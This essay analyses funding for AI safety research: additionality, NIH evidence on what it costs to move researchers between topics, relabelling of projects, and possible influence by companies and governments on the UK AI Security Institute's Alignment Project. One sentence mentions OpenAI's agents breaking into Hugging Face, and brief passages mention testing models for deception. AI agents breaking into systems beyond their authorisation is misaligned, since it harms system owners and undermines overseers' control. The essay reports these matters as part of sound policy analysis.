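Only ten of the 20 years are additional, so each extra year of safety research costs £300,000. A science minister would also subtract the seven years that other fields have lost.

Paying for work that another funder would have supported can still lead to more safety research. The other funder has saved £900,000. If it spends half of that on different safety projects, the call has indirectly paid for three more years of research, and the additionality rises from 50% to 65%.

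### The price of a change of direction

The best evidence on how hard it is to get researchers to change topics comes from US medical research. Scientists propose their own topics for most NIH grants, but the NIH also runs targeted calls, each offering roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020) used these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money scientists want in order to change topics.

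Myers measured how similar the text of each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. Two texts score highly if they often use the same rare terms. His data covered over 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, and scientists applied in only about one case in 1,800. He then estimated how much the chance of applying rose when the topic was closer to a scientist's past work, and how much it rose when the call offered more money. Together, these estimates show how much more money a call must offer to make a scientist as likely to apply when its topic is further from their past work. Since a larger budget also attracts rivals, Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and allowed for that.

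He found that scientists would accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work only for about four times as much expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a one-in-four chance of $400,000 would therefore want a certain $400,000, or the same chance of $1.6 million, to make that change. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year.

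One standard deviation is a modest change. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation less similar. For a larger move, Myers (2019), in *scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing 30% of her research. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

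Grants tied to a subject mostly attract people who are already close to it. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the subject had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared winning and losing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A targeted call may still be worth its extra cost, because it seems to attract more productive scientists.

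Changing research direction is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useless for another subject, whereas the same processors can train a medical chatbot or test a model for deception. Economists and mathematicians may need no new equipment. But an AI researcher who is willing to change jobs can take a better-paid job at a company.

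The price of moving each researcher may also rise as a funder tries to move more of them. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), which models how scientists change subjects, assumes for simplicity that each move between two given fields costs the same. But it acknowledges that in practice the cost climbs faster as less adaptable scientists have to switch. A government that doubles its AI safety budget may therefore get less than twice as many newcomers.

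### Newcomers and new labels

If the NIH estimate applied to AI, a grant would have to be about £3 million to make many people change 30% of their research, well above the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million. Yet more than 800 teams applied. Some probably already worked close to the subject, and the first application was short enough that others could apply without having decided to change direction.

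Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 60 winners were new to AI safety. The call was open to beginners, but AISI told career changers at its webinar that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

Established researchers can enter a field without giving up their old methods. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are applying the economics of incentives to AI, which is much easier for them than learning to train models. This could produce either ideas that AI specialists would never have had or general economic theory with a few paragraphs about AI, and it wouldn't be clear from the grant's title which to expect.

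*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the descriptions of projects funded by the EU and the NIH with the publications that followed. Funding priorities clearly changed the projects, but their effect on the published research was more moderate. The difference may be due partly to relabelling and partly to practical limits on what researchers can produce. Either way, a funder that judges its influence by the titles of its grants, without looking at the resulting papers, will probably overestimate it.

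AISI could run a similar check on the Alignment Project. An outsider with access to the applications could compare the earlier work each team listed with its proposal, and later with its papers. If the papers are about AI safety and the earlier work wasn't, the team has probably moved into the field. Repeating the comparison three years after the grant ends would show whether the team stayed.

Work that makes AI more capable is harder to classify. Silverstein and Ganguli's more predictable training method could help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. AISI says their project will also test whether a technical change can "speed up convergence and improve performance". Faster training would help careless developers as much as careful ones. But developers are unlikely to adopt a safer training method that gives worse results, so the team has good reason to test performance.

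This one project doesn't show that the call mainly paid for better AI, and nobody seems to have measured how common such overlap is among safety grants. There is evidence of a related problem in model testing. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with their general ability, so a developer can appear to improve safety just by building a more capable model.

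### Why companies and governments pooled their money

Those who fund a call can also affect what researchers study. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project, as do public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia, philanthropists and private investors. When the UK government announced the new funding, it gave a separate figure only for OpenAI.

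OpenAI argues that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company wanted to support work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped improving. This is a plausible reason to fund outsiders, because the company's own researchers have to concentrate on the models it is building.

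Pooling also saves assessment costs, because AISI can assess a proposal once for several funders. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects at the average of £450,000 each, and AISI had already found promising proposals that it could not afford to fund.

### Possible influence and documented influence

Company money could bias the choice of projects. OpenAI benefits from research that makes its training methods safer, but research showing that those methods can't work for more advanced models would embarrass it. AISI's rules allowed such a preference to affect funding decisions, because each funder could score applications by its own criteria. AISI's guidance listed the project's five shared criteria but not the additional ones that funders might use.

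OpenAI says that its contribution did not influence the selection process, and the dates partly support this. Applicants submitted their first proposals in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its funding in February 2026, so its money is unlikely to have affected what they proposed. It could have affected the final choice among the 101 shortlisted projects, because AISI was still raising money in late November. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had supported the project since its launch, so we cannot judge their influence from the dates.

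The project also has personal links to AI companies through its advisory board, which includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The AI Security Institute itself needs good relations with companies because it relies on them for access to unreleased models. In October 2026, its home page advertised a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind.

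All this shows that companies could influence the Alignment Project, but nobody appears to have documented a case in which a company blocked, favoured or altered one of its grants. The evidence of company influence is much stronger in medicine, where systematic reviews have found that drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. But those companies often pay directly for trials of their own products, whereas OpenAI's money goes into a fund that a government institute runs.

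Companies may have more power when they give access instead of cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies are supporting the new lab in this way. Ministers could replace a philanthropist's cash if it stopped, but they couldn't buy a closed model elsewhere if OpenAI withdrew it. A lab that discovered a serious weakness in that model might therefore hesitate to publish the finding.

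Philanthropic money isn't always separate from the industry either. The next wave of donations, worth $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Donors whose wealth is in those shares would lose money if safety research led to strict limits on AI. Philanthropists can still pay for work that embarrasses a company, though. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

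### Testing the safeguards

Suppose AISI's panel ranks a proposal 30th of the 101 full applications, there is money for 60, and OpenAI is paying for 12. The proposal would test whether OpenAI's main safety training fails when a model works alone for several days.

If OpenAI may choose its 12 from the panel's top 60, it can avoid this proposal without changing the list of winners, because another funder will pay for it. But if OpenAI chooses four projects that the panel ranked below 60th, four better proposals lose their places. Pooling all the money prevents this. A company that disliked the results could still refuse to contribute again, so the fund would be safer with several years' money in advance.

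A published list of who funded what would help outsiders notice a pattern. AISI has named the winners, but its announcement didn't match them with their funders. The list would be most useful if it also included the projects the panel ranked below the funding cutoff. Without those, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had displaced better proposals or paid for 12 good ones.

Public criteria help only if they are the ones funders use. AISI could let funders add their own criteria but require them to publish these before the call opens. A company could legitimately say that it prefers to fund theory, but it would find it harder to admit publicly that it doesn't want to fund tests of its own products.

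Recusal, where someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision, deals with personal interests better than with an organisation's. AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. Recusal achieves very little if an OpenAI employee leaves the room while the panel discusses a test of OpenAI's model, but the company later scores the same proposal by its own criteria.

The right to publish is the weakest part of the Alignment Project's published terms. AISI told applicants that any limits on publishing would depend on the type of project and the source of the money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. It expected companies that received private investment to face more restrictions, for commercial reasons. The licence lets the project use and share a team's inventions, but it doesn't guarantee that the team can publish a paper about them.

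Some delays are reasonable. If a team finds a way to make a commercial model explain how to produce a weapon, the company should have time to fix it before the team publishes. A better rule would give funders 90 days to raise security problems, let an independent expert decide whether to remove dangerous details, and otherwise guarantee publication. The guarantee should cover negative results, because a funder could otherwise discourage their publication just by replying slowly.

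None of these safeguards helps if a researcher never submits a critical proposal because she hopes to work for OpenAI one day. This matters for the whole field because, as *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns, researchers become worse at finding each other's mistakes if competition for grants makes their views more alike. Comparing proposals from the Alignment Project's first round with those from a second, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, might show whether applicants had become less critical, but the second round has not taken place.

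### When the government sets the subject

Governments have their own interests. In February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Critics such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected to the exclusion of bias.

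AISI's grants are mixed evidence of a change in what it funds. The Challenge Fund, which opened a month after AISI changed its name, had a narrower subject than the Systemic Safety Grants, which AISI launched under its old name. But the Alignment Project, which opened that summer, was broad enough for economists and cognitive scientists, and only one of its two main research questions mentions "our collective security". AISI has also continued to study how AI models persuade people.

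The new emphasis may have changed how applicants describe their work more than the work itself. AISI told people asking about the Alignment Project that research on data privacy was eligible if it was linked to "AI safety and security risks". This gives privacy researchers a good reason to add a paragraph about hostile states to proposals they have already written.

Ministers have a better claim than companies to choose what is studied, because voters can remove them. They may also know about threats that researchers don't. But a government that uses AI in its police and armed forces may not want to pay for research that finds fault with those systems, and AISI is part of a government department. The field loses little from AISI's narrower remit if another public funder pays for work on bias, but that work may stop if every funder adopts the same priorities.

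Officials can soften political pressure by widening a call for research. Members of Congress regularly ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, partly because patients' groups lobby them, and these diseases often appear later in the agency's targeted calls. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus. Myers points out that the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered other dangerous viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Scientists who thought another virus was the greater threat could still apply.

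Security policy can also lead researchers to change subject without any call for proposals. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had difficulty getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened, and that many changed subject. Both effects were stronger in fields that the study classed as high-risk. Scientists who change subject know less about the new one, and its specialists may be slow to recognise their work. AI safety researchers also work across borders, so if governments began to treat foreign collaboration on advanced AI as a security risk, some might leave the field even while those governments were funding it.
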